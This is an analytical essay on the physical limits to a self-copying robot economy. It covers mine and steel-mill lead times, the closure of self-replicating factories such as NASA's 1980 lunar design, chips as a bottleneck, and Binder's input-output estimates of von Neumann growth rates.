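
The National Mining Association, which represents American mining companies, supported this study but did not supply the data.

Permits account for part of the first two stages, and the time they take depends on the country. They can take seven to ten years in the United States but only about two in Australia and Canada, according to Manalo (2023). But Michigan issued a permit for the Eagle nickel and copper mine just over a year after the owner finished its studies. Governments can also take permits back. Ecuador approved the Loma Larga gold project in June 2025 and revoked its licence four months later, after farmers and Indigenous groups protested that it threatened their water.

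Financing problems and low metal prices also delay mines. The owners of Bystrinskoye, a copper mine in eastern Russia, finished their studies in 2011 but didn't open it until 2018, partly because they had trouble raising the money. A company may also leave a deposit undeveloped for ten years only because the metal is cheap, and those years count toward the lead time.

None of these samples seems to include iron ore, but Simandou in Guinea shows the same pattern. Exploration there began in 1997, according to S&P Global (2026), and the first ore shipped in late 2025. Project Blue's *Simandou's first shipment* (2025) attributes the delay to political instability, ownership disputes, weak ore prices, cost and difficult transport. The project cost $20 billion and needed a 650 km railway and a port. Once the owners had settled the finance and ownership, construction went quickly for a project of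 that size, according to Mining Indaba.

Simandou shipped its first ore before the mine was finished. It has two operators, each planning to produce 60 million tonnes a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Rio Tinto's half was producing at a rate of only about 10 million tonnes a year, and the mine was 84% built. Rio Tinto expects to reach full output in the second half of 2028, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Rio Tinto Q3 global iron ore sales up 3%* (2026). Lead times that end with the first ore therefore leave out two or three years of growing output at a large mine.

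A government that quickly granted permits and guaranteed finance could probably cut the 16 years to four or five for a deposit that geologists have already studied. The world has many such deposits, including most of its iron ore reserves. Expanding an existing mine, or opening another pit beside it, should be faster still because the railway and power lines are already there. Manalo left some mines of this kind out of his 2023 sample. Robots working through the night could shorten construction, but they wouldn't speed up lawsuits over land. Some sites are also slow to develop for physical reasons, such as Resolution, a copper project in Arizona where the ore lies a kilometre underground.

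### Steel mills

A steel mill usually takes less time to set up than a mine, because its builders can choose the site and don't have to find a deposit first. Between 1970 and 1973, South Korea built the first stage of its Pohang steelworks, which used blast furnaces and could make about a million tonnes of steel a year. The Big River mill in Arkansas, which melts mostly scrap in an electric furnace, took a little over two years from ground-breaking in 2014 to its first steel.

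China is the best example of how fast a whole steel industry, rather than a single mill, can grow. Its output rose from about 130 million tonnes in 2000 to about 640 million in 2010, doubling about every four and a half years. Demand was strong, the government wanted the growth, and Chinese firms were building the necessary mines, ports and power stations at the same time. An industry run by people might grow somewhat faster in an emergency, but nothing in the history of steel suggests that it could double every year.

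Building the robots alone wouldn't require such growth, because they would use only a small share of today's steel output. Steel mills would become a limit if the economy tried to double its stock of buildings and machines within a few years.

### Starting more mines at once

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, argues that long construction times need not slow growth. A reader objected that a mine takes more than a decade of exploration and studies, 1.8 years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years of construction. Davidson replied that if a mine takes three years to build, companies can start enough of them to multiply output eightfold every three years, equivalent to doubling it every year. This would take a larger share of the robots' labour, but he considers that manageable because mines make up a small part of the world's industrial equipment.

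The arithmetic is right. If mines take L years to open and demand doubles every T years, the new capacity in preparation at any time must be

2^(L/T) − 1

times the capacity already in operation. The table uses the S&P averages for the 127 mines.

| Stages still to complete | Demand doubles every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction only (2.3 years) | 3.9 times | 1.2 times | 0.4 times |
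| Decision and construction (3.8 years) | 13 times | 2.7 times | 0.7 times |
| Everything from discovery (15.7 years) | 53,000 times | 230 times | 7.8 times |

Davidson's reply works well for construction. Simandou's two halves cost $20 billion to build and will together ship 120 million tonnes of ore a year, so doubling the world's supply would take about 22 such projects and some $430 billion. Doubling capacity every year for three years would mean adding seven times today's capacity. At the same price per project, that would cost about $3 trillion, or around 1% of the world's economic output in each of those years. Building so many projects at once would probably raise the price of each, since the makers of trucks, crushers and rails would have to expand as well.

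The reply fails if preparing a mine includes finding the deposit. Nobody could explore and study enough deposits for a mining industry 53,000 times its present size, so growth that fast has to rely on deposits that companies already know about. Known iron deposits are large enough for several doublings, but known deposits of the heavy rare earths used in magnets would run out much sooner.

If demand surged at the end of 2027 and nobody had prepared for it, mines that already had permits would produce their first ore around 2030, and the largest would need another two or three years to reach full output. Starting ten times as many mines would not produce ore any sooner. Companies could avoid the wait only by building before the demand appeared, and miners who did this in past booms often ended up with too much metal and low prices.

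Investors would have to pay for capacity several times larger than the market had ever needed. Davidson's critic added that interest rates might rise sharply in an economy growing that fast, making it very expensive to finance a mine that earns nothing for three years. Davidson accepted that this would raise the cost, but expected revenue from such rapid growth to cover it.

Permits are harder than construction to speed up by working on many mines at once. Ten crews can dig ten pits in the time one crew digs one, but a permit office with the same staff would fall behind if it received ten times the applications. Governments could hire more staff or relax the rules, and Manalo reports that many mining countries have introduced reforms in the last few years. He expects local communities and Indigenous groups to keep a decisive influence on which mines go ahead.

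## What it takes for a production chain to copy itself

People build the mines, mills and gearbox plants that now limit robot production. If robots built them instead, the supply of parts could grow along with the fleet. The whole production chain, rather than any single robot, would then copy itself. The chain includes the mines, the smelters, the machine tools that cut metal into parts, the parts plants, the power stations, and the robots that build and run them all. It has copied itself once there is twice as much of each.

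How fast it can keep doing this depends on what it still has to buy from outside.

### Von Neumann's machine in a sea of parts

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) traces the idea of a self-copying machine to the mathematician John von Neumann, who took it up after his work on the first electronic computers in the 1940s. He had to get around an apparent paradox. A machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, but that description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself too, and so on.

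Von Neumann imagined a machine with an arm, floating in a "sea" of spare parts and following instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, throws it back if not, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies the tape into the second machine and switches that machine on. The first machine uses the tape first as instructions and then as something to copy, so the tape never has to describe itself.

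He later worked out a mathematical version on a grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. He designed a pattern that could compute anything a general-purpose computer can and build any pattern made of the available states, including a copy of itself.

The proof doesn't cover where the parts come from. Von Neumann saw that the problem becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. A robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise finished robot can "reproduce" very easily. A humanoid that assembled others from delivered gearboxes, motors and computers would have a harder task, but would still depend on other people's factories for almost everything.

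### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, NASA and the American Society for Engineering Education brought researchers to the University of Santa Clara, where one team designed a factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), popular books had already spread the idea of self-copying robots, but technical papers had hardly discussed it. The team wanted the factory to be fully automatic because sending workers to the Moon is dangerous and expensive.

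The first factory, or seed, would weigh 100 tonnes and produce its own weight in new equipment in one working year. Its platform would be 120 metres across. The table gives the team's estimates for the eight subsystems.

| Subsystem | Task | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | helps mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into a floor of basalt slabs | 12 |
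| Mining robots | dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | separates soil into elements | 15–76 |
| Fabrication | casts and machines parts | 0.1–20 |
| Assembly | stores parts, assembles and repairs machines | 6–7 |
| Computers | control the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | supplies electricity | 22 |
| Total | | 63–146 |

The team chose the figures of 100 tonnes and one year rather than calculating them. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and was within the range of earlier estimates for related designs, 15 to 433 tonnes. Some equipment also couldn't be made much smaller, since the smallest workable chemical plant of the chosen type weighed about a tonne. The subsystem estimates then showed that a seed of about this size might work. The estimates for the machines that make the parts are very uncertain, with the highest about 150 times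 the lowest.

In the study's growth table, each working year equals two calendar years, presumably because most places on the Moon are dark half the time. According to the study, output could match that of all human industry, then about 4 billion tonnes a year, after 18 years of growth, which is 36 calendar years by the table's count.

It also assumes that all the factories work together. If each factory builds only its own copy, the number of factories doubles every working year and reaches 512 after ten. If they all work on one copy at a time, each copy comes into use sooner and helps build the next, so the number grows 2.7-fold a year and passes 12,000 after ten years. A robot economy on Earth would resemble the second case, because a finished machine tool can start work before the rest of its factory is ready.

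The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, from the same year, assumes much faster equipment. It describes a 37-ton lunar installation whose machine shop could, in 90 days, copy itself, the chemical plant and the launcher that sends material into space. The six-ton chemical plant would process 60 tons of material in that time. The two estimates are so far apart that neither design is good evidence for how long a real chain would take.

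### Closure

Freitas and Gilbreath use closure for the degree to which a production system can supply its own needs, and divide it into three kinds:

- Matter closure means that the system can obtain all its materials and turn them into all its parts.
- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to do so.
- Information closure means that it can control the whole process without outside help.

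A production chain also has to make enough of each part, fast enough. A chain that can produce every kind of bearing still lacks closure if it makes only half as many as it needs.

Designers reach closure by filling gaps. If a factory can't make its own bearings, they add a bearing machine, but that machine has parts of its own and some of them may need yet another machine. Whether this process ever ends depends on how many new kinds of part each existing kind brings in. If the average is k, a design that starts with N kinds of part ends up with

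total kinds of part = N / (1 − k)

as long as k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the list doubles, and at k = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If k is 1 or more, the list never ends.

The team couldn't prove that its factory could make all of its own parts. The appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that just listing the parts would take tens of thousands of hours of work, so the team assumed that the seed had about a million parts of 100 grams each, in perhaps a thousand different kinds. It also assumed that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser cutting could make most of them. One casting robot would have to make a mold every 30 seconds, day and night, for a year. This makes it plausible that the factory could make its own brackets, shafts and wire. Electronics would need a separate plant of about 7 tonnes, and the lower total in the table is too small to include it.

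The study also reports that earlier designs for manufacturing in space reached 90–96% closure. Those designs made other products and didn't copy themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide. The remaining 4–10%, called "vitamin parts" in the study, would come from Earth and might include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new equipment. Two to 14 kg was enough to reach 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kg for a factory designed to use only 18 elements, but almost 3,000 kg for one that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry. The last 10% requires so much more soil because it includes elements that are rare in ordinary lunar soil. These figures don't apply on Earth, where most of these elements can be mined from separate, concentrated ores. Using fewer elements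 would still help on Earth, which is one more reason to build motors without dysprosium.

Industry on Earth as a whole already has full closure, since everything it uses comes from its own mines and factories. But it relies on billions of people, and nobody knows the smallest set of machines that could do this without them. For a robot economy, "outside" means the parts of world industry that robots can't yet copy. While the robot-run share is small, it can buy what it lacks, so incomplete closure hardly matters. It starts to matter when robots need more of some component than the rest of industry can make.

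### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose each new robot needs a mass v of parts that the chain can't make, and outside suppliers can deliver S a year. However many mines and mills the robots build,

robots per year ≤ S / v

An 80 kg robot at 99% closure needs 0.8 kg of outside parts, so building a billion robots a year would take 800,000 tonnes of them.

For example, a chain that made everything in an 80 kg robot except its 4 kg of magnets would have 95% closure. If it also made four fifths of the magnets, closure would rise to 99%. In the table's scenario, robot output starts at 1 million a year and doubles every year. Robots get all of the 215,000 tonnes of magnets now made each year, but this supply doesn't grow.

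| Closure | Magnets from outside, per robot | Highest output per year | Reached after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 kg | 54 million robots | 5.8 years |
| 99% | 0.8 kg | 270 million | 8.1 years |
| 99.9% | 0.08 kg | 2.7 billion | 11.4 years |
| 100% | none | no limit from magnets | never |

Once output reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as the outside supply. If the magnet makers increased output by 10% a year, robot production would slow from doubling every year to growing 10% a year, even if every other part of the chain could still double.

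Each tenfold cut in outside parts delays the limit by a little over three doublings. Going from 99% to 99.9% closure therefore delays it as much as going from 90% to 99%, though it involves far less material and parts that are probably much harder to make. Only full closure removes the limit. Designers can achieve it by having the chain make the missing parts or by changing the robot to do without them.

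Closure by weight can also mislead, because the supply of each missing part limits output separately, however little the part weighs. A robot that lacks one 5-gram chip is more than 99.99% complete by weight but useless. The same formula gives the output limits for gearboxes and screws when parts are counted in pieces instead of kilograms.

Human attention can also be an outside input. If one person could supervise 100 robots, a fleet of 10 billion would need 100 million supervisors. The number of people willing to do the job would then limit the fleet, even if robots made all their own parts.

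### Starting crude and importing less each time

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, revisited the lunar factory, this time with 3D printers and better robots. To avoid launching 100 tonnes, the team, from NASA's Kennedy Space Center, proposed a first set of equipment that weighs only 7.7 tonnes but can't copy itself. It includes five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled from Earth.

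This set builds a second generation that is worse than the first. Lunar soil at first yields only poor alloys, so the new machines must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations refine better metals and add plastics and chemicals, and by the fourth the machines are as light as the originals. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and advancing to the present in a few decades. The advance could be much faster than the first time because the inventions already exist.

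Earth supplies less of the electronics with each generation. The second generation imports finished electronics boxes, while the third makes its own circuit boards and imports only the chips. The fourth builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and the fifth uses them to make chips. Electronics make up only about 390 kg, or 5%, of the first set's weight. The table is based on that set and shows how many sets a year one tonne of imported electronics could equip.

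| Generation | Electronics made on the Moon | Imports per set | Sets per tonne of imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 390 kg | 2.6 |
| 3 | 90% | 39 kg | 26 |
| 4 | 95% | 20 kg | 51 |
| 5 | 99% | 4 kg | 256 |
| 6 | 100% | none | no limit |

Without the last step, the mass of imports would grow as fast as the industry. In the model, the tiny chips alone become too expensive to launch within a few decades.

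If the factories work as fast as they can, the plan takes six generations of two years each and 41 tonnes of launched equipment, and ends with 40,000 tonnes of machinery and as many as 100,000 robots. At half that speed, it needs only 12 tonnes from Earth but ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 robots. The percentages for electronics are targets the team set, and the results assume that lunar factories would meet them, with no evidence that they could. The team also left out the cost of developing the technology and paying the remote operators, and describes the whole assessment as very rough.

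The model is most sensitive to how long a machine takes to make its own weight in parts. The 3D printers on sale at the time produced 0.10–0.15 kg of metal or plastic an hour. At 0.1 kg an hour, a 300 kg printer would need 3,000 hours to print its own weight, or about four months running nonstop. With power only 70% of the time, this would take nearly six months (Metzger and colleagues give three, apparently by mistake). The printers would also have to make all the other equipment, so each generation would take up to ten years. The team concluded that printing should be at least four times as fast, or that the printers should make molds and most parts should be cast.

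Factories on Earth already cast, stamp and forge parts far faster than this, and a robot economy here could start with the best existing machines instead of a crude set. It could still follow the same order, buying the hardest parts at first and learning to make them before it needed more than suppliers could provide.

Metzger and colleagues also avoid the word "self-replicator", because no factory in their plan contains everything needed to copy itself. One laboratory could make chips and ship them to sites across the Moon. Industry on Earth works this way too. A specialised plant can be large and efficient, but the rest of the chain then depends on it, and that dependence is greatest for chips.

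### Whether chips would hold the chain back

Chips are probably the hardest part for a production chain to make for itself. Making them takes extremely pure chemicals, dust-free buildings and some of the most complicated machines in existence, each with thousands of parts that are useful for little else. A chip plant therefore adds many new kinds of part to the closure formula for each one it supplies. Metzger and colleagues include 80 tonnes of construction equipment in their third generation, mainly to put up the buildings for electronics. That is more than ten times the weight of everything in the first generation.

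A reader of Binder's series on the AI industrial explosion argued that advanced chips could be the main limit on doubling the world's physical capital. Chip making is very complex and has long lead times, so doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult even with enormous spending. The reader thought this limit might appear only after the fourth doubling, when the economy was already 16 times as large. Another reader pointed out that the difficulty may lie mostly in the most advanced chips, which require extreme ultraviolet lithography, and that older kinds could be much easier to scale up.

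Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of the necessary capital to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Like Davidson on mines, he said companies can make up for long lead times by starting more plants at once. But he was describing an economy already arranged for fast growth, so his reply doesn't show how quickly today's industry could reach that state. He also admitted that he hadn't studied chips in detail and that a shortage within a larger industry might not show up in his model.

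Binder's own figures support the first part of his reply. He assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. That is about $3,300 per worker. The buildings, equipment and infrastructure in his American data come to about $34 trillion, or over $200,000 per worker, so data centres would add less than 2% to that amount.

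The result depends heavily on how much computing a robot needs to do a person's work. Binder uses a middle estimate, but the plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. If robots needed ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, the data centres would cost only about 15% as much as the rest of the capital. If they needed a hundred times as much, the data centres would cost more than the rest of the capital. Binder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a lot, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

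His point about lead times also holds up in a simple case. Suppose chip plants take three years to build and companies spend the money evenly over that time. An industry that doubled every year would have about 2.4 times as much money in unfinished plants as in working ones. The rest of the economy could afford that if the industry made up a few percent of all capital.

But money may not be enough if suppliers have to expand one after another. If the makers of lithography machines needed two years to enlarge their factories before chip companies could start three-year projects, the total delay would be five years. The capacity in preparation would have to be 31 times what was already running, instead of 7 times.

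*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the next part of Binder's series, models the transition from today's economy. It limits each industry by its existing capacity and by how much of its output other industries use. This is the right kind of test for chips, because a small industry can hold back a large one if nothing can replace its product. The chip industry's share of costs doesn't settle whether it would do so, since the outside-parts formula applies whether the missing chips would have made up 2% or 20% of the robot economy's capital.

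Chips therefore seem more likely to delay the early doublings than to stop growth permanently, provided that robots eventually learn to build chip plants and the machines inside them. Until then, the chain could use older chips where possible. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors than those from Earth but to work well enough for machines designed around them. Motor controllers and sensors could probably use such chips with little trouble, but the AI that directs the robots would need many more of them, and more electricity, to do the same amount of computing.

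## How fast a self-copying economy could double

A production chain that makes all its own parts can grow only as fast as it turns its output into new capacity. For a whole economy, this limit is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which all industries can expand together if they use fixed methods and reinvest everything they make. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this idea to American government statistics and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. The economists Trammell and Korinek also expect that automating all production, so that machines can copy themselves, would greatly raise growth even without automated research.

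### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy makes only two things. Mills use machines to make steel, and workshops use steel and machines to make more machines. Some of the machines are robots, so the economy needs no workers. Its methods are fixed:

- Each new machine contains 2 tonnes of steel.
- Making a tonne of steel a year takes a quarter of a machine, so one machine in a mill makes 4 tonnes a year.
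- Making one machine a year takes three quarters of a machine in a workshop.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

The general balance for any such economy is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs. Ax is what the industries use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. Each column of the tables A, D and B belongs to one industry and lists what it uses up, wears out and owns per unit of output. If the economy makes s tonnes of steel and m machines a year, the balance becomes

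s = 2m

m = 0.1 × (0.25s + 0.75m) + g × (0.25s + 0.75m)

Replacing s with 2m turns each bracket into 1.25m. Dividing by m then gives 1 = 0.125 + 1.25g, so g = 0.7 a year.

In an economy with 125 machines, 50 would work in mills that make 200 tonnes of steel a year, and 75 would work in workshops that turn that steel into 100 new machines. Twelve or thirteen machines wear out each year, so the total grows by about 87 a year, or 70%. New machines start work at once and help to make others, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.7, or just under a year. If every machine needed a human operator, growth would stop once the economy ran out of people.

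Government tables are in dollars rather than tonnes, but this doesn't by itself change the calculated growth rate. If a tonne of steel costs $500 and a machine costs $3,000, workshops buy 33 cents of steel per dollar of machines, and mills own $1.50 of machines per dollar of yearly steel output. The growth rate is still 0.7, because it depends only on these two numbers multiplied together, and a higher steel price would raise the first and lower the second in proportion. Dollar figures become misleading when one industry sells many different products, or sells the same product at different prices.

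### The same calculation with 398 industries

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into an input-output table, which is the A in the balance. Binder used the 2017 edition, with 398 industries. He built B and D from official estimates of each industry's equipment and buildings and of how quickly they lose value. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2–4%. He also added public roads, water systems and power companies, since private industry relies on them.

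Wassily Leontief, who developed these tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). This is good evidence that the tables can be used to predict demand for materials a few years ahead. But it doesn't test the estimated growth rate of a robot economy, because no economy has ever run without human workers.

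Binder replaces the workers by adding two industries, robots and computing. A robot costs $30,000 and, because it works day and night, replaces about four people who each cost $70,000 a year. Replacing manual workers takes robots and a share of a data centre to control them, while replacing office workers takes only the computing. He assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace people.

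The table from *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the annual growth rate as each limit is added. The middle column is for the Census Bureau's "emergency" level of production, the most that plants could produce in a wartime mobilisation with staff working around the clock and normal pauses for maintenance.

| Limits included | Plants run as they do now | Emergency level | Every hour of the week |
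|---|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects a robot economy to run somewhere between the last two columns. The emergency growth rate is 0.788 a year before accounting for depletion and delays, and 0.59 after, which doubles the economy in 1.2 years. If people consume part of the output, doubling takes about 2.2 years. If plants ran no harder than today's, doubling would take 1.5 years even with full reinvestment, and 3 years with consumption.

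At these rates, the economy takes much longer to double than a robot takes to repay its cost. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour for all 8,760 hours of the year earns about $260,000, so it repays its cost in six weeks. But building another robot also requires machine tools, factory buildings, power stations and steel mills, which take far longer to reproduce. Robots make up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

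The assumed cost of replacing labour matters more than Binder suggests. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 to 18 months. He later wrote that such an increase would not significantly affect growth, which is hard to reconcile with his own result. The increase is plausible, at least for robots. A $100,000 robot that works at a third of human speed costs ten times as much for the same work as a $30,000 robot that works at human speed, and Binder estimates that current humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

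The results are broadly similar for other countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using a coarser table of 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies shift profits in ways that inflate measured output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital figures look unreliable. The remaining rates range from 0.39 in Germany (doubling in 1.8 years) to 0.68 in France (doubling in 1 year). The US rate is 0.54 with this table and 0.61 with one of 398 industries, so some of the variation between countries probably comes from the statistics.

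*The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves out China, which makes over half the world's steel and nearly all its magnets. When a reader asked about this, Binder said he had found no reliable data. He expected a self-copying economy to double somewhat faster there, because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

### Why costlier ore hardly slows the growth

To see how much poorer ore would slow growth, Binder multiplied the equipment that each kind of mining needs and calculated the growth rate again, starting from 0.788 a year:

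| Industry that needs more capital | 2 times | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.751 |
| Mining of iron, gold, silver and other metals | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.643 |
| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.233 |
| All mining, including oil and gas | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.166 |

For the first several doublings, he estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much mining capital, and iron about 1.5 times as much. He estimates that this would add 0.02 years to each doubling. At those multiples, the table gives a figure closer to 0.01 years, so he may have rounded up or included other minerals. Either way, each doubling would take only four to eight days longer.

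The effect is small because mining makes up about 4% of the investment supply chain, which is everything industries produce, directly or indirectly, to make new equipment and buildings. Even if mining needed twice as much capital, the whole chain would need only about 4% more. Oil and gas matter far more, since wells and pipelines make up most of the capital in mining.

This reasoning fails if costs rise a hundredfold or more, as they might for copper from ordinary rock. If about a tenth of all capital wore out each year, a rough extrapolation of the copper row suggests growth of about 0.6 a year when mining needs a hundred times as much capital, and 0.2 when it needs a thousand times as much. Such an economy would use aluminium instead of copper.

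Binder's multipliers stop at an economy ten times today's size, which growth of 0.59 a year would reach in about four years. If iron mining started from today's output and grew at the same rate, known reserves would run out in about six years and all identified iron in less than eight. The 0.59 rate is therefore best applied only to the first three or four doublings.

Binder also estimates the capital needed for new equipment from the average for existing equipment. The official capital figures subtract wear, so a half-worn steel mill counts for about half its original price. If it still makes as much steel as a new mill, the figures understate what new capacity would cost. If new capacity took 50% more capital than they imply, and a tenth of that capital wore out each year, the emergency rate would fall from 0.79 to about 0.5, a much larger change than any caused by the metals. A new mine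 may also need its own railway and port, as Simandou did, while an established mine already has them.

### Waiting for factories to open

A half-built factory contains steel and machinery but produces nothing. The faster the economy grows, the more output it gives up by waiting. If each unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, and these start work after a delay of L years, then

g = r × e^(−gL)

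With r = 0.79 and a six-month delay, g falls to 0.59. Binder's full calculation gives 0.58 for the same delay, so the simple formula works well here. His table treats buildings and equipment separately, and its figures are for the emergency level before depletion.

| Delay for equipment | No delay for buildings | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
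| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The delays in the table are averages over all the materials in a project. The first steel beam sits idle for the whole construction period and the last for almost none of it, so a factory that takes a year to build has an average delay of about six months. Binder uses six months for buildings and one month for equipment in his main result. Even with delays of two years for buildings (about four years of construction) and six months for equipment, the economy would double in 1.5 years.

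Mines fit the same pattern once builders have a site. At a growth rate of g, a delay of L years has the same effect as multiplying the capital needed by e^(gL). The average mine takes 2.3 years to build, so the capital spent on it waits a little over a year on average. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, that wait has the same effect as doubling the capital the mine needs. For metal mining, this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.01 a year, which supports Davidson's argument that companies can make up for slow construction by starting more mines at once.

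But construction is a small part of the 16 years between discovery and first production. Binder doesn't model exploration. In a later version with separate delays for each industry, he assumes that AI removes all regulatory delay, and he shortens construction to the fastest times builders have achieved, allowing for processes such as setting concrete and curing furnace linings. That version gives 0.68 a year before depletion, for an industry with plenty of known deposits and permission to mine them.

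Delays would matter more in a faster economy. If better methods doubled productivity, r, from 0.79 to 1.58, a six-month delay would limit the growth rate, g, to 0.97, an increase of only about 65%.

### How much people would consume

A growing economy could spend part of its output on houses, food and holidays. Binder uses a standard economic model, named after Frank Ramsey, for how much a planner would choose to reinvest:

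chosen growth rate = (g − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. His results match a ρ of 0.1 a year and an η of 1.5. With those values and g at 0.59, growth would be about 0.33, and the planner would reinvest a little over half of net output. With η at 1, the most common answer in a survey of more than 200 economists, growth would be 0.49. With η at 2, it would be about 0.25, or a doubling every 2.8 years.

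Binder also says that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to be based on the rate before depletion and delays, because half of 0.59, the rate that includes them, would give a doubling time of 28 months.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* questioned whether anyone would want so much output, and one asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that the owners of the machines might compete in an arms race or try to remake the world according to an ideology, neither of which has a natural limit. Binder also points to competition. If two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. This gives governments a reason to reinvest heavily, but people in rich countries now consume about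 four fifths of what they produce, and voters may want to keep doing so.

### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies only when every industry is the right size relative to the others, and today's economy is far from those proportions. The table compares each industry's current share of American output with its share in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

| Industry | Share now | Share in the fastest-growing economy |
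|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |

The steel-and-machines economy grows more slowly at first if it starts with the wrong proportions. Suppose 100 of its 125 machines are in the mills and only 25 in the workshops. The workshops make 33 machines a year, but 12 or 13 of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock of machines at first grows at only 17% a year while unused steel piles up. If every extra machine goes to the workshops, the first doubling takes 1.7 years and restores the right proportions. After that, the economy doubles every year.

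Binder did the equivalent calculation for the United States with 71 industries. He required consumption to stay at least at today's level, and used the output of power and other utilities to measure the size of the economy, since everything needs energy. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Utilities are the slowest of the essential industries. These times, counted from full automation, assume that plants run at the emergency level:

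| Assumptions | Utilities output doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reinvestment, no delays | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Half of output reinvested, half-year delay | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 30% reinvested, one-year delay | 6.7 years | more than 10 years |

Binder summarises this as about four years for the first doubling and another two years for the second. Scrapping or converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and housing is little help in making machines.

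A simpler version explains why the first doubling takes several years but not decades. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output into an automated sector that grows at the rate g, and each dollar of yearly output takes c dollars of capital. The new sector matches the old economy after

t = ln(1 + gc/s) / g

Binder estimates that this would take about five years if investors put in 13% of output, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, and about twelve years if they put in 0.1%. Starting with so much less adds only about seven years because growth compounds.

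In the 71-industry model, the robot fleet passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run at the emergency level. At one doubling a year, the fleet would pass 10 billion four to six years later. Robots are too small a part of the model's economy to limit its growth, but the model's industry categories are too broad to show a shortage of planetary gearboxes or neodymium magnets.

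Shifting from services to machinery would use up iron reserves sooner than overall growth suggests, because metal output would grow faster than the economy. If the American economy were arranged to grow as fast as possible, primary metals would have roughly eleven times their present share of it, measured at today's prices. Metal output would have to double about three and a half times to reach that share, even before the economy got any larger. The world as a whole would shift in the same direction but by less, because China and other countries already make far more steel per dollar of output than the United States does.

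### Faster growth with different methods

All of these estimates are based on the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Binder therefore also calculated how fast the economy could grow if companies redesigned production for robots, using only methods that already exist or once existed. He estimates a von Neumann rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

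Removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs, raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. This is the most convincing of his changes. He then assumes that AI brings ordinary plants closer to the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he treats about a third of that gap as fixable by better management.

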